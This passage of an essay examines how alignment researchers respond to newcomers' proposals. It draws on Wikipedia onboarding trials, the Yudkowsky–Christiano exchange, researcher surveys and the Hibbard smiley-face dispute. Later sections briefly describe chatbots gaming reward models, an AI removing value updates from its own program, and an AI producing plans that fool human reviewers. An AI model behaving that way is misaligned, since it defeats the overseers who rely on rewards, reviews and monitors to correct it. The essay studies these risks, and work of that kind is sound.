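Wikipedia has also tried several kinds of help that, like an FAQ, are prepared in advance, and the experiments are discouraging.

The Wikipedia Adventure was a tutorial in the form of a game. The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* describes how the game's designers and outside researchers surveyed its users and ran a randomized trial. Users loved the tutorial, but people who were offered it didn't go on to contribute more than people who weren't. Similarly, readers' praise for an alignment FAQ may not show that it leads newcomers to contribute.

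A much larger trial covered 27 Wikipedias in languages other than English. In *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023), Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues invited randomly chosen newcomers to a page with help articles, a named mentor they could ask questions and a list of articles that needed easy improvements. The page had no detectable effect on retention. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 3% fall to a 10% rise in the odds of staying. The page also didn't increase the number of useful edits newcomers made or change the proportion of their edits that other editors rejected.

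The page did raise the chance that a newcomer would make a first edit, by about one percentage point at most. It helped people who had signed up with nothing particular in mind. But about a quarter of newcomers were already in the middle of an edit when they registered, and the invitation distracted them and made them less likely to finish. The designers now wait until the edit is done before showing the invitation. A reading list might similarly distract an alignment newcomer who arrives with a half-written proposal, although that distraction could be useful.

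Bayer (2024), in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*, called the researchers' phrase "modest gains" a bit generous. An earlier trial on four Wikipedias had found that the page improved both retention and productivity, but neither gain appeared in the larger trial. An alignment group that tries a new welcome page on a few dozen people and sees more of them stay shouldn't put much faith in the result.

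### Somebody to ask

The Teahouse is a help forum on the English Wikipedia where experienced editors answer every newcomer's question personally and politely. It is much like the alignment question threads, except that newcomers are sought out and invited. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) reports a pilot study of the forum. Early research compared invited newcomers who came with invited newcomers who didn't, and the ones who came were probably keener already.

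A later experiment fixed this. It covered 14,766 people who had registered within the past two days, made at least five edits and received no serious warning. The researchers invited 11,674 of them and withheld invitations from the other 3,092, chosen at random, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Teahouse retention analysis* confirms. Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) reports preliminary results in which invited people did more than 10% better than the others on two measures of staying. This gain is relative, so if 100 people in a group would have stayed without an invitation, more than 110 would have stayed with one. The comparison includes invited people who ignored the invitation, so the effect on those who used the forum may have been larger.

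The researchers had planned six comparisons, and only these two reached significance, with p-values of .048 and .031. A standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about .008. The researchers argued that the result was unlikely to be a fluke because the near misses pointed the same way. But all the comparisons counted edits by the same people, so it isn't surprising that the results agreed.

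Morgan and Halfaker (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, reported higher short- and long-term retention among newcomers invited to the Teahouse, whether or not they had been very active. Other researchers still suspect a false positive. Bayer (2021), in *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention*, describes their own experiment on the French Wikipedia, with 57,084 new accounts and a plan published in advance. Welcome messages had no significant effect on whether people made an edit within a week, even when they included an offer of personal help from a mentor.

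Both results could be right, because the French message went to new accounts in general and offered help to anyone who replied, while the Teahouse invitation went to people who had already made five edits and pointed them to a place where others were asking questions. Still, the French study is larger and more careful, and an offer of engagement is unlikely to keep many newcomers if few of them accept it.

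The best available evidence on links comes from exchanges in the Teahouse. In *Investigating Social Interaction Factors for Newcomer Retention in Wikipedia Teahouse*, Zhou, Sun and Terveen (2024) examined 16,007 exchanges and counted people as having left after 90 days without an edit. The table shows how the risk of leaving varied with a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each feature of the exchange.

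| Feature of the exchange | Size of the difference | Risk of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| More links to Wikipedia's policies | 1.7 links | 10.9% higher |
| Longer first answer | 66 words | 5.5% lower |
| More messages in the conversation | 2.4 messages | 5.3% lower |
| Longer wait for the first answer | 6 hours | 2.6% lower |

The differences in the table may reflect which newcomers were asking rather than how they were answered, so they are weak evidence that answerers should write more and link less. People who have broken a rule tend to ask questions whose answer is a policy, and they may have been about to leave anyway. Newcomers who intend to stay are more likely to write back, which adds messages to the conversation. The last row is a reason to doubt the others, since few people would recommend keeping newcomers waiting. Slower answers may be better ones, as Zhou and colleagues suggest,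 but they say this needs more investigation.

Even a small gesture may help newcomers stay. In an experiment with Wikipedia's "thanks" button, receiving a single thank-you raised retention by 2 percentage points, for example from 11% to 13% on the Arabic Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab. The people thanked didn't spend measurably more time editing. They had also already done something that deserved thanks, whereas an alignment researcher would first have to find a worthwhile part of the newcomer's proposal.

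Newcomers may also take criticism differently if they arrive together. *Effects of Collective Socialization on Newcomers' Response to Feedback in Online Communities* (Tausczik, Farzan and colleagues, 2018) reports two randomized experiments in which joining Wikipedia as part of a group changed how people responded to feedback. Wentworth's trainees at MATS went through their criticism in a group, which may be one reason they could abandon projects several times in a summer without dropping out.

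### Matching the studies to the four replies

None of these studies compared a dismissal with a link, a full reply and an FAQ. The closest matches are these:

| Reply in alignment | Closest comparison elsewhere | Randomized? | Result for retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short dismissal | Reverted and unreverted edits (Halfaker and colleagues) | No | About half the odds of staying |
| Short dismissal, friendlier | Personal and standard notices (Geiger and colleagues) | Yes | Mixed, with no clear gain |
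| Short dismissal with a reason | Explained and unexplained removals (Jhaver and colleagues) | No | More people say they would post again |
| Link to a known objection | Answers with more policy links (Zhou and colleagues) | No | Higher risk of leaving |
| Engagement | Invitation to a help forum (Meta-Wiki) | Yes | Over 10% better on two measures, but disputed |
| Engagement, offered but not given | Welcome message with a mentor's offer (Bayer) | Yes | No difference |
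| FAQ | Home page with help and tasks (Warncke-Wang and colleagues) | Yes | No difference |

The large differences come from observational studies, while the randomized trials mostly found small effects or none. Part of the reason must be that people who receive harsh or brief replies were already different from other newcomers. A researcher is more likely to dismiss a proposal that looks careless, and its author may have been less committed than someone who wrote a careful one.

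But the trials also tested milder things than rejection. Nobody randomly rejected good edits to see who left, so rejection itself could do a lot of damage even though nicer wording hardly reduces it. If so, alignment researchers would gain more by rejecting fewer good newcomers than by polishing their form messages.

### Why an edit isn't a research proposal

Someone who corrects a date on Wikipedia may spend a minute on it and not plan to edit again. Most of the people in these studies would have left anyway. Even among newcomers who cared enough to ask a question at the Teahouse, only about half were still editing after the first day, and about a fifth after a year. An alignment newcomer, by contrast, may have spent months on a proposal and be thinking about changing careers.

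That could make a dismissal more harmful, because it rejects much more of a person's work, or less harmful, because someone so committed won't give up over one comment. The Wikipedia figures don't show which effect is stronger, so they don't justify telling a researcher that a curt reply halves the chance of keeping a newcomer in alignment.

Newcomers can also learn more from a revert than from a short dismissal. A reverted editor can see exactly which words someone removed and can try again the same afternoon. After a short dismissal, the engineer with the AI critic has no quick way to find out what would be acceptable. The learning that made reverts worthwhile on Wikipedia may therefore depend on feedback that alignment newcomers seldom get. The ELK contest was an exception, because entrants could check a new idea against the published counterexamples before submitting it.

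Engagement probably also varies more in alignment than at Wikipedia's Teahouse, where a host can usually answer a formatting question correctly in 70 words. An alignment researcher who spends half an hour on a proposal may help the newcomer understand a problem they will work on for years. Trials of welcome messages can't show whether that kind of help keeps newcomers in the field.

Retention is also an imperfect measure of success, since it includes an author who submits a tenth chatbot-written framework but excludes an engineer who leaves LessWrong annoyed by a one-line dismissal and spends the next year testing AI critics at work.

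## What outsiders conclude about the field

A machine learning researcher can form an opinion of alignment from a single web page, without posting a proposal. Such readers don't appear in any retention figures, though some have more to offer than most people who do. Other outsiders control money. Karnofsky, for example, was advising donors when the institute's supporters told him he had misunderstood. Around June 2016, two established researchers argued over what outside experts would think of one page.

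### Advice for people with a total solution

*Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, which Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, is addressed to newcomers with a single idea that they think solves everything. The idea might be a simple goal for the AI, a rule for every developer to follow, or "a large diagram full of boxes with lines to other boxes".

Yudkowsky advises newcomers to find out why researchers think the problem is hard and then to work on one small part of it. Anyone who still believes in a complete solution could show exactly how it handles one well-defined part. An idea should be clear enough that, if it's wrong, someone can show this today rather than in 20 years. He also suggests looking for flaws in other people's proposals. Since most proposals fail, a newcomer who expects to find a flaw is probably right, whereas one who defends a complete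 solution is probably wrong.

This is good advice, and entrants in the ELK contest had to follow much of it. But Yudkowsky also judges ideas he hasn't heard. He admits he can't explain what is wrong with the reader's idea without knowing the details, then adds, "we've got a strong prior against it at this point". He also jokes that building a well-behaved AI must be very difficult, since so many people solve the problem in the first 15 seconds.

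He then asks for some understanding. Everyone in the field has already heard a dozen terrible total solutions, he writes, and probably didn't enjoy discussing them. Researchers who would rather talk to people they know may still be interested in outsiders. In any field, experts seldom make time for a stranger who seems unaware of the usual difficulties.

LessWrong's moderators complained that they lacked time, but Yudkowsky is describing a lack of patience, which more time wouldn't fix. Impatience is a believable reason for not replying, but a poor one for making fun of a reader who came to the page for advice.

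### How the page looks to an expert

The surviving copies of the discussion don't show who wrote each comment. The critic was almost certainly Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center. The person replying credits the critic with "act-based agents", AIs that try to take the actions their user would approve of, and that was Christiano's idea. That person had been editing the page, and LessWrong's copy lists Yudkowsky as its creator.

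Christiano shared the worry that people new to alignment would rediscover existing ideas, or fail to. But he thought the page could sound condescending. It might suit a random person discussing alignment on LessWrong, but not a machine learning researcher new to the subject. He didn't think it would help such a researcher, even one whose idea was wrong.

He also worried that MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked, would dismiss mainstream views on how to do good research, even though he thought the wider research community knew much more about this than MIRI did. Each side tended to ignore the other because the other ignored it, and could see that the other was doing badly as a result.

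The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected many of the outsiders' dismissals of AI risk in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). One is that many leading safety researchers don't write code and so aren't qualified to judge the risk. Newcomers hear a similar complaint, that they haven't read enough, and neither complaint answers an argument. Another dismissal is that most AI researchers aren't worried, to which Yampolskiy replies that truth isn't decided by vote. A newcomer could give the same reply to an alignment researcher who appeals to what everyone in the field already knows.

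Christiano doubted the page's main advice as well. He argued that many plausible approaches look like attempts to solve everything at once because they divide the problem differently than MIRI did. He imagined a community that worries about robots injuring people, offending them or stealing. A visitor says the community needs a better theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts that nobody has yet worked out), which was one of MIRI's research topics, and sets out a long plan. The community, unsure what to make of it, suggests starting with a subproblem, such as stopping robots from injuring people.

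He admitted that the comparison was unfair. Still, it shows a real drawback of telling newcomers to start small. This seemingly modest request obliges them to accept the field's list of subproblems, and an expert from another field may be right to think the list is wrong.

His point about Arbital's format matters most for the field's reputation. The articles were unsigned and read like a consensus, so a reader annoyed by one could only be annoyed with Arbital. Readers are more likely to hold an unsigned page, or a forum's standard rejection message, against everyone involved than a rude comment from a named researcher, which mainly harms that researcher's reputation.

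### Yudkowsky's unanswered question

Yudkowsky agreed that the page was "problematic in present form" and thought his colleague Rob Bensinger should probably rewrite it. He said the page was too much of an attempt to rescue people who think they have solved the whole problem in 15 seconds, a group that he said unfortunately included some prestigious people. He softened the surviving page by removing some of the wording that Christiano had objected to and making a couple of edits so that it would seem to address only outright cranks.

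He then asked how Christiano would handle the 15-second solvers, including high-status ones, or whether the field should just accept that it would always have them, but nobody in the thread answered.

Yudkowsky gives part of an answer in his own article, where he suggests that people with a broad solution walk through how it solves one part of the problem. A researcher can ask for this in a sentence without insulting anyone, and a person who has thought for only 15 seconds will usually find it hard to do. To address Christiano's objection, the researcher could let the other person choose the part.

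Yudkowsky worried that Christiano's proposal for act-based agents was too simple an idea to solve as much as Christiano claimed. He didn't object to ambition itself or to how Christiano had gone about the work. The idea was open to criticism, and Christiano was defending it in detail.

Christiano also asked for an example of a proposal that an outsider could usefully check for flaws. He thought MIRI's existing results were only loosely connected to safety, so it would be a mistake to invite someone who cared about controlling AI to criticise a result on logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky suggested utility indifference, which means trying to balance an AI's goals so that it has no preference about whether its off switch is pressed. The surviving page gives the same example, which is a good exercise for a newcomer.

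### Who keeps quiet

Six years later, Yudkowsky described a different frustration in the preamble to *AGI Ruin*. He said that people have different ideas about why humanity would survive AGI, and that some get upset if he doesn't address theirs first. He gave up trying to please them all and published what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants".

A graduate student in mathematics who was moving into alignment wrote a list of disagreements with the post but mentioned it only after Christiano had published a similar one. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would keep such a list private, and said that people who disagreed should speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions.

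Another commenter told Yudkowsky that he had a blind spot about his own position. The commenter argued that when a respected figure writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone else's attempts are, most readers conclude that they should keep their ideas to themselves, whatever the author meant. A layperson in the same discussion said they would never post their questions on LessWrong, because even if Yudkowsky didn't put them down, someone who had learned from his example would.

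The student gave less dramatic reasons for not publishing. The main one was the effort of turning private notes into a proper post, followed by fear of looking like a self-important newcomer. Anger was a lesser reason. The student thought *AGI Ruin* was unhelpful at best and didn't want to publish something harsher than they would later endorse. One reader preferred Yudkowsky's bluntness and would have taken a plan to him first because he so obviously wasn't trying to impress anyone.

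This testimony comes from a handful of people. It shows that a famous researcher's tone can keep a capable person from speaking up, though tone may not be the main reason for the silence. The thread probably understates the problem, because people who felt too intimidated to comment are missing from it.

### When established researchers dismiss each other

People have since made the same complaint about how established researchers treat one another. In a harsh post-mortem on the alignment field, Wentworth took it for granted that most of the field's work was worthless, but made an exception for ILIAD, a conference friendly to theoretical research. One of ILIAD's organisers was flattered by the mention but uneasy that the conference was being pulled into what looked like a culture war within alignment. The organiser thought the post unfairly dismissed a lot of solid work and would antagonise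 people whose support theoretical researchers needed. The organiser also thought that some people around MIRI and LessWrong had long felt superior to mainstream research, and that this was getting worse as AI safety became more mainstream and their influence shrank.

Someone who sided with Wentworth replied by asking what a researcher should do in a hypothetical case. The researcher knows of several problems that would defeat any attempt to align AGI, and some colleagues agree. The researcher explains these problems to tens or hundreds of newcomers, but nearly all of them go on to do work that the same problems defeat. The person also asked whether the organiser's advice was simply to be less snooty.

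This grievance is more serious than Yudkowsky's in 2016, because bad ideas are only tiresome if explaining their flaws works. After a hundred failed explanations, there is some reason to doubt both the explanation and the claim that the problems are fatal. The replier was confident that most people in the field just didn't understand the problems, and cited conversations with many of them and their choice of research topics. The organiser said that people in the criticised areas understood the problems very well, but the replier didn't believe it.

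One reader found Wentworth's post so exaggerated that they treated all its arguments as suspect. Other readers disagreed, but this is a rare first-hand report of tone making an argument less believable. Another reader thought Wentworth could have softened the post without losing much of its substance.

### What the surveys measured

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers what they think of alignment researchers' manners. The closest evidence is about what they think of the arguments about AI risk and the risk itself.

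*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a pilot study, compared machine learning researchers' reactions to eight introductions. The researchers liked Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* best and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI least, although Carlsmith's work is popular among effective altruists. Schulman's dialogue ranked in the middle. In written comments, researchers criticized too much emphasis on fear and too little empirical evidence, and some wanted to hear from AI researchers.

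The ranking doesn't show which of these mattered. Participants could see the authors' names and read the texts in a set order. A commenter pointed out that the favourites also said less about existential risk, so readers may have been reacting to the conclusion rather than the presentation. Another commenter objected to the study's apparent assumption that the arguments were right and only needed better framing, and found it suspicious that outside AI researchers got so little intellectual credit. This complaint is similar to the one Christiano made in 2016.

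Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about 9% of them safety researchers. The shares who agreed with five of the statements were:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
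| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

The last row comes closest to measuring the field's standing, and it is encouraging. The first two rows add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that the danger is exaggerated and that researchers should worry about it. An alignment researcher who treats everyone with doubts as an opponent will misjudge these people.

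Many respondents didn't know the standard objections. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the off-switch argument, or knew only the name. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the risk plausible are more likely to learn the vocabulary. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and people already interested in safety may have been more willing to answer.

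Field also gave respondents one of four short readings, chosen at random. Three were about the dangers of AI or other technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. None clearly changed respondents' opinions, but only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Talking with people may affect their beliefs more than sending them a link. Vael Gates, who worked on the pilot study of introductions, had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments and asking for their reactions. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is weak evidence, because there was no comparison group and people may overstate how much a friendly interviewer influenced them.

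*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey here, is less flattering to the field. It analysed responses from 4,260 researchers in mid-2024. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the safety field's focus on speculative, long-term dangers.

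That reading goes a little too far, because the question allowed only one worry. Even the most common answer, malicious use, got only 11%. A researcher who takes existential risk seriously but worries more about malicious use would not be counted in the 3%, so the result doesn't contradict Field's 77%, which came from asking whether researchers should be concerned at all. The answers are also more than two years old.

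Neither survey can separate dislike of how alignment researchers behave from disagreement about the risk, but an experiment could. If Arbital's page history survives, someone could show randomly chosen machine learning researchers either the original page or the version Yudkowsky softened. The researchers would then say how dangerous they think AI is and whether they want to read more about alignment. If the two groups differed only in whether they wanted to read more, tone would be the likely reason.

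### Inviting experts in

Alignment researchers have their own reasons to want outside help. Those surveyed for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* generally doubted that current research programmes covered the full range of plausible approaches.

*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (Lau, Irving and colleagues, 2026) appeals directly to other disciplines. It is based on a talk Geoffrey Irving gave in October 2025 as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper estimates that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. Because so few have been tried, a complexity theorist, an economist or a cognitive scientist may have a better chance of finding an important new approach in alignment than in an older field. The paper's example is cryptography, where a few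 ideas about operations that are easy to do but hard to undo made public-key encryption possible.

On his page, Yudkowsky asked newcomers to learn how alignment researchers divide up the problem. Lau and colleagues want alignment researchers to do more of the translating, by writing clear problems in each discipline's language and stating what each version leaves out. They also admit that the field's concepts are fuzzy and that this can frustrate people from more mature subjects. An expert who reads that has less reason to feel stupid when the field's terms don't make sense.

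UK AISI makes a similar argument when addressing cognitive and social scientists. People's judgments guide how AI systems are trained and checked at every stage, but researchers have hardly studied how reliable those judgments are, and a psychologist can start on that question without first reading half a million words on LessWrong.

This approach answers Christiano's objections better than a politer version of the Arbital page would. But Lau and colleagues don't report how many outside experts have taken up alignment as a result, or whether their ideas were good. The appeal also targets specialists with tools to offer, so it does little for a hobbyist with a rough proposal.

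### The cost of publishing weak proposals

A field can also lose respect by being too welcoming. An outside expert who opens LessWrong and finds a chatbot-written theory of alignment may conclude that alignment researchers can't tell good work from bad. About 5% of the respondents in O'Donovan's survey named hype as their greatest worry about AI, and such a page would be unlikely to reassure them. Nobody seems to have measured how often outsiders reach this conclusion.

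Weak posts can also hurt later newcomers, because a reader who has seen many of them may skip a good one. The mathematics student who feared looking self-important didn't blame readers for expecting little, since LessWrong had a fair number of rambling posts by people with a shallow understanding of alignment.

Even so, a put-down from a well-known researcher probably does more damage than a bad proposal from a stranger. Most visitors can guess that an unknown author with a score of minus 20 doesn't represent the field, but they have no such reason to discount the researcher.

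The Alignment Forum was meant to give experts a place to read filtered work, and one commenter argued that LessWrong could therefore be more tolerant. The forum has also filtered out comments by insiders. One such comment, which now appears only on LessWrong, mocked people who reason about AI by loose analogy and suggested that anyone stupid enough to argue that way might not be smart enough to build anything dangerous.

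## How often a dismissal loses a good idea

A dismissal loses a good idea only if the idea later proved useful, the dismissal delayed it, and the newcomer's own version contained the useful part. A delay is unlikely if other people were already working on the idea or if nobody could have built it yet. The newcomer's version matters because a proposal as vague as "let the AI learn from people" will match many later successes.

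None of the three cases below clearly passes all the tests.

### Hibbard and the smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who wrote visualization software, suggested a way to make very intelligent machines safe. He argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous, and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines good motives instead. Developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

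Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so its values shouldn't be a single number. He was new to alignment in 2001, as was nearly everyone else.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes the published chapter, in which Yudkowsky adds that such an AI would seem to work during development and fail only after it became smarter than its programmers.

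In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to a mailing list, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused Hibbard's idea with a primitive neural network, assumed a poor implementation and ignored a newer version. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky's example contradicted itself, because the AI was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

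Yudkowsky (2006) answered the first message the next day. He said he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted him to quote particular people, and most others had made the same mistake only in conversation or in hasty emails. He offered to link to Hibbard's rebuttal in a footnote. But he insisted that the problem was general and Hibbard hadn't described any algorithm that avoided it.

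Yudkowsky's main argument in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 post, was that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way people would. A superintelligent machine could easily see that a molecular smiley face isn't a person and still put both in the category that earns a reward. He illustrates this by counting the possible rules for recognising smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images. A rule has to assign yes or no to each image, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible rules.

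A huge number of rules for what counts as a smile fit any realistic set of training photos. Some of these rules count molecular smiley faces as smiles and others don't. No molecular smiley faces appear in the photos, so the photos can't show which kind of rule the AI has learned. A bigger network trained on the same photos has the same problem.

In his third email of the exchange (2006), Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". But he pointed out that people agree about most classifications, and thought that an intelligent enough machine would learn to agree with them if it was rewarded for doing so. He had already replaced the permanent recogniser in his 2004 version with a machine that would keep learning what happiness was from people's agreement or disagreement. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two versions, and later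 objected that the new machine would mass-produce whatever it counted as a programmer saying yes.

Yudkowsky put a lot of work into engaging with Hibbard's proposal. But he also wrote in *Magical Categories* that most people who wanted to work on the problem were utterly unsuited to it, and used Hibbard as an example. One reader objected to his "belittling tone". Another agreed with his general point but called the smiley faces one of the stupidest examples he could have chosen, and suggested an AI that drugs the water supply, which really would make everyone content.

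### What Hibbard changed his mind about

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his proposal was flawed, but not in the way Yudkowsky had emphasised. By then he had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction", and he now thought the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He cited a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey for the general problem. He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong.

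The flaw Hibbard admitted is close to the drugged water supply, and also to a second scenario in *Magical Categories*, in which the AI learns exactly what a human smile is and then wires people's faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky had a version of the stronger objection by 2008, but most of the argument was about the weaker-sounding one. Hibbard might have changed his mind sooner if Yudkowsky had started with an AI that alters people. That is a guess, but if it's right, a vivid example can make a good objection easier to reject.

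Hibbard stayed in the field after the dispute. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser, the director of Yudkowsky's institute, treated him as a colleague. Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation", meaning that an AI might understand what people want without wanting it too. Hibbard said he had no proof of a solution, and that their different levels of worry came down to intuition.

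That December the institute gave Hibbard its prize for the best AGI safety paper at a conference in Oxford (Hobson 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*). It also made him a research associate, according to his web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*.

The winning paper proposed a two-stage design, which Hibbard (2019) explains in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*. The first stage learns about the world and each person's preferences but doesn't act. The second stage acts, choosing between possible futures according to how the learned models of present-day people would rate them. This addresses the flaw Hibbard had admitted, because changing people later wouldn't change the ratings. He wrote that the paper had since been largely forgotten, and felt vindicated when the well-known AI researcher Stuart Russell published similar ideas.

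Hibbard also kept finding problems in his own designs. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers an AI that regularly updates an imperfect model of what people value. Such an AI might remove the updates from its own program, since a later version with different values would do worse when judged by its current values.

### What training on human feedback shows

Modern chatbots learn partly by a method that resembles Hibbard's 2001 proposal, in which one system learns to recognise what pleases people and its judgments become the reward for another. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives much the same reason for this method as Hibbard did, that nobody can write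 down exactly what people want.

Hibbard was also right to expect so much from learning. In 2006 Yudkowsky told him that reinforcement learning "is not the true Way". Interviewed by Muehlhauser (2015) in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard said he knew of no compelling AI system based on logical deduction, whereas systems that learned from data were succeeding at Atari games and quiz shows. Learning systems have since become far more successful than logic-based ones, although today's models learn most of what they know by predicting text, not from rewards.

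But Yudkowsky's worry has come true in a mild form. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calling the reward model "just a vibe check". If developers train a chatbot against it for too long, the chatbot finds answers that score well but aren't good. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* warns that training a reward model to predict people's preferences isn't the same as making it a good teacher. Gaming a reward model is the same kind of failure as the molecular smiley face, because the system finds something that the learned category includes but people would leave out.

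The more frightening part of Yudkowsky's argument is still untested, because developers can notice that a chatbot is gaming its reward model and stop the training. They couldn't do that with a machine strong enough to resist them. A chatbot's good understanding of human values doesn't settle the matter either, for the reason Muehlhauser gave. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, seems to have made a similar point in a comment on *Magical Categories*. He argued that a superintelligent machine wouldn't confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident, but could still fill the world with smiling faces if that was its goal.

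The 2001 proposal therefore passes the first test for today's systems but not for the superintelligent ones that Hibbard had in mind. Even for today's systems, researchers disagree about how much the method matters. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one researcher thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if its makers had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Another replied that this would have been much more work and harder to control.

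There is no evidence that the dismissal delayed anything. Hibbard wrote in 2006 that nobody yet knew the algorithms his idea required. The researchers who developed training on human feedback don't seem to have taken the idea from Hibbard or been discouraged by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's low opinion of reinforcement learning may have kept some safety researchers away from the subject for years, but nobody seems to have looked into this.

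On the third test, Hibbard deserves partial credit. His proposal had the two steps, but it lacked the comparisons between answers and a way to keep the second system from exploiting the first. The dispute was still going on in 2022, 21 years after the proposal, when Quintin Pope complained that nobody had clearly explained why rewarding an AI for making people smile must fail.

### AI that helps to align AI

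The most common idea on Wentworth's 2022 list of newcomers' bad ideas was training an AI to help align AI. AI companies now routinely work on several versions of it. One suggestion on the list was to have one AI interpret another's internals, and within about a year OpenAI had used one language model to write labels for the neurons of another. By December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was relying on related research. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving workable, and that such tools were becoming the basis of monitors the company already used.

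Lindsey's team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be the main defence against a misaligned model. The hardest part of the original idea, which is for people to judge whether an AI's plan for aligning its successors is good, also remains unsolved.

One argument for pessimism is that, of all the possible ten-page plans that would look good to a human judge, only a tiny fraction would actually be good, since being good is a demanding extra condition. An AI that searches for plans people approve of will therefore probably find a bad one. The reply is that the same argument would apply to plans written by people and to any imperfect judge, so it leaves out how well the judges can tell good plans from bad. Fooling someone in a short review is easy, but if the review is long and includes well-informed critics, doing good work may be easier than faking it. AI critics could help, provided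 they improve people's judgment faster than other AIs improve at misleading them.

The idea has proved useful, though not as a complete solution, and Wentworth objected to treating it as one. His dismissal is very unlikely to have delayed it, because the companies working on it had their own research teams and reasons to continue. OpenAI had already trained a model to criticise summaries, and Hubinger defended the whole family of ideas in the comments under Wentworth's forum post.

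A dismissal could have put off individual newcomers. Someone who gave up on AI critics in 2022 because an expert called them a bad idea might otherwise have done good work on them by now. In that case the field lost some of that person's work, even though the idea survived. The three tests don't measure this loss.

The third test is the hardest to apply here, because "train an AI to find faults in another AI's plan" doesn't explain how to do it. Researchers still had to work out where to get plans with known faults, how to tell whether the critic was helping, and what to do when it found nothing. If a newcomer had answered one of those questions, dismissing the proposal could have lost a useful idea. Nobody has searched old proposals for such answers.

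### Teaching an AI with stories

Another simple-sounding idea is to teach an AI good conduct by giving it good things to read. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from deciding what to do. Stories about AIs that behave well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

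When the researchers trained a model more directly, on cases that closely resembled the test, it did better on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. It had apparently learned to handle those cases without becoming better behaved in general.

Seven months later Lindsey was less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow situations. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over to new situations, which is compatible with Lindsey's account of what often happens. But a good result on one test of fictional dilemmas isn't strong evidence about how a more capable model would behave when the stakes were real.

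Newcomers have very likely suggested something similar, since raising an AI on good examples is an obvious thing to try. But there doesn't seem to be a well-documented exchange in which a newcomer proposed this and an established researcher dismissed it, so the second and third tests can't be applied. The standard reply would probably have been Muehlhauser's point about motivation. A newcomer could hardly have known without experiments that teaching a model to give advice would work better than drilling it on the test.

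### Are simple ideas underrated?

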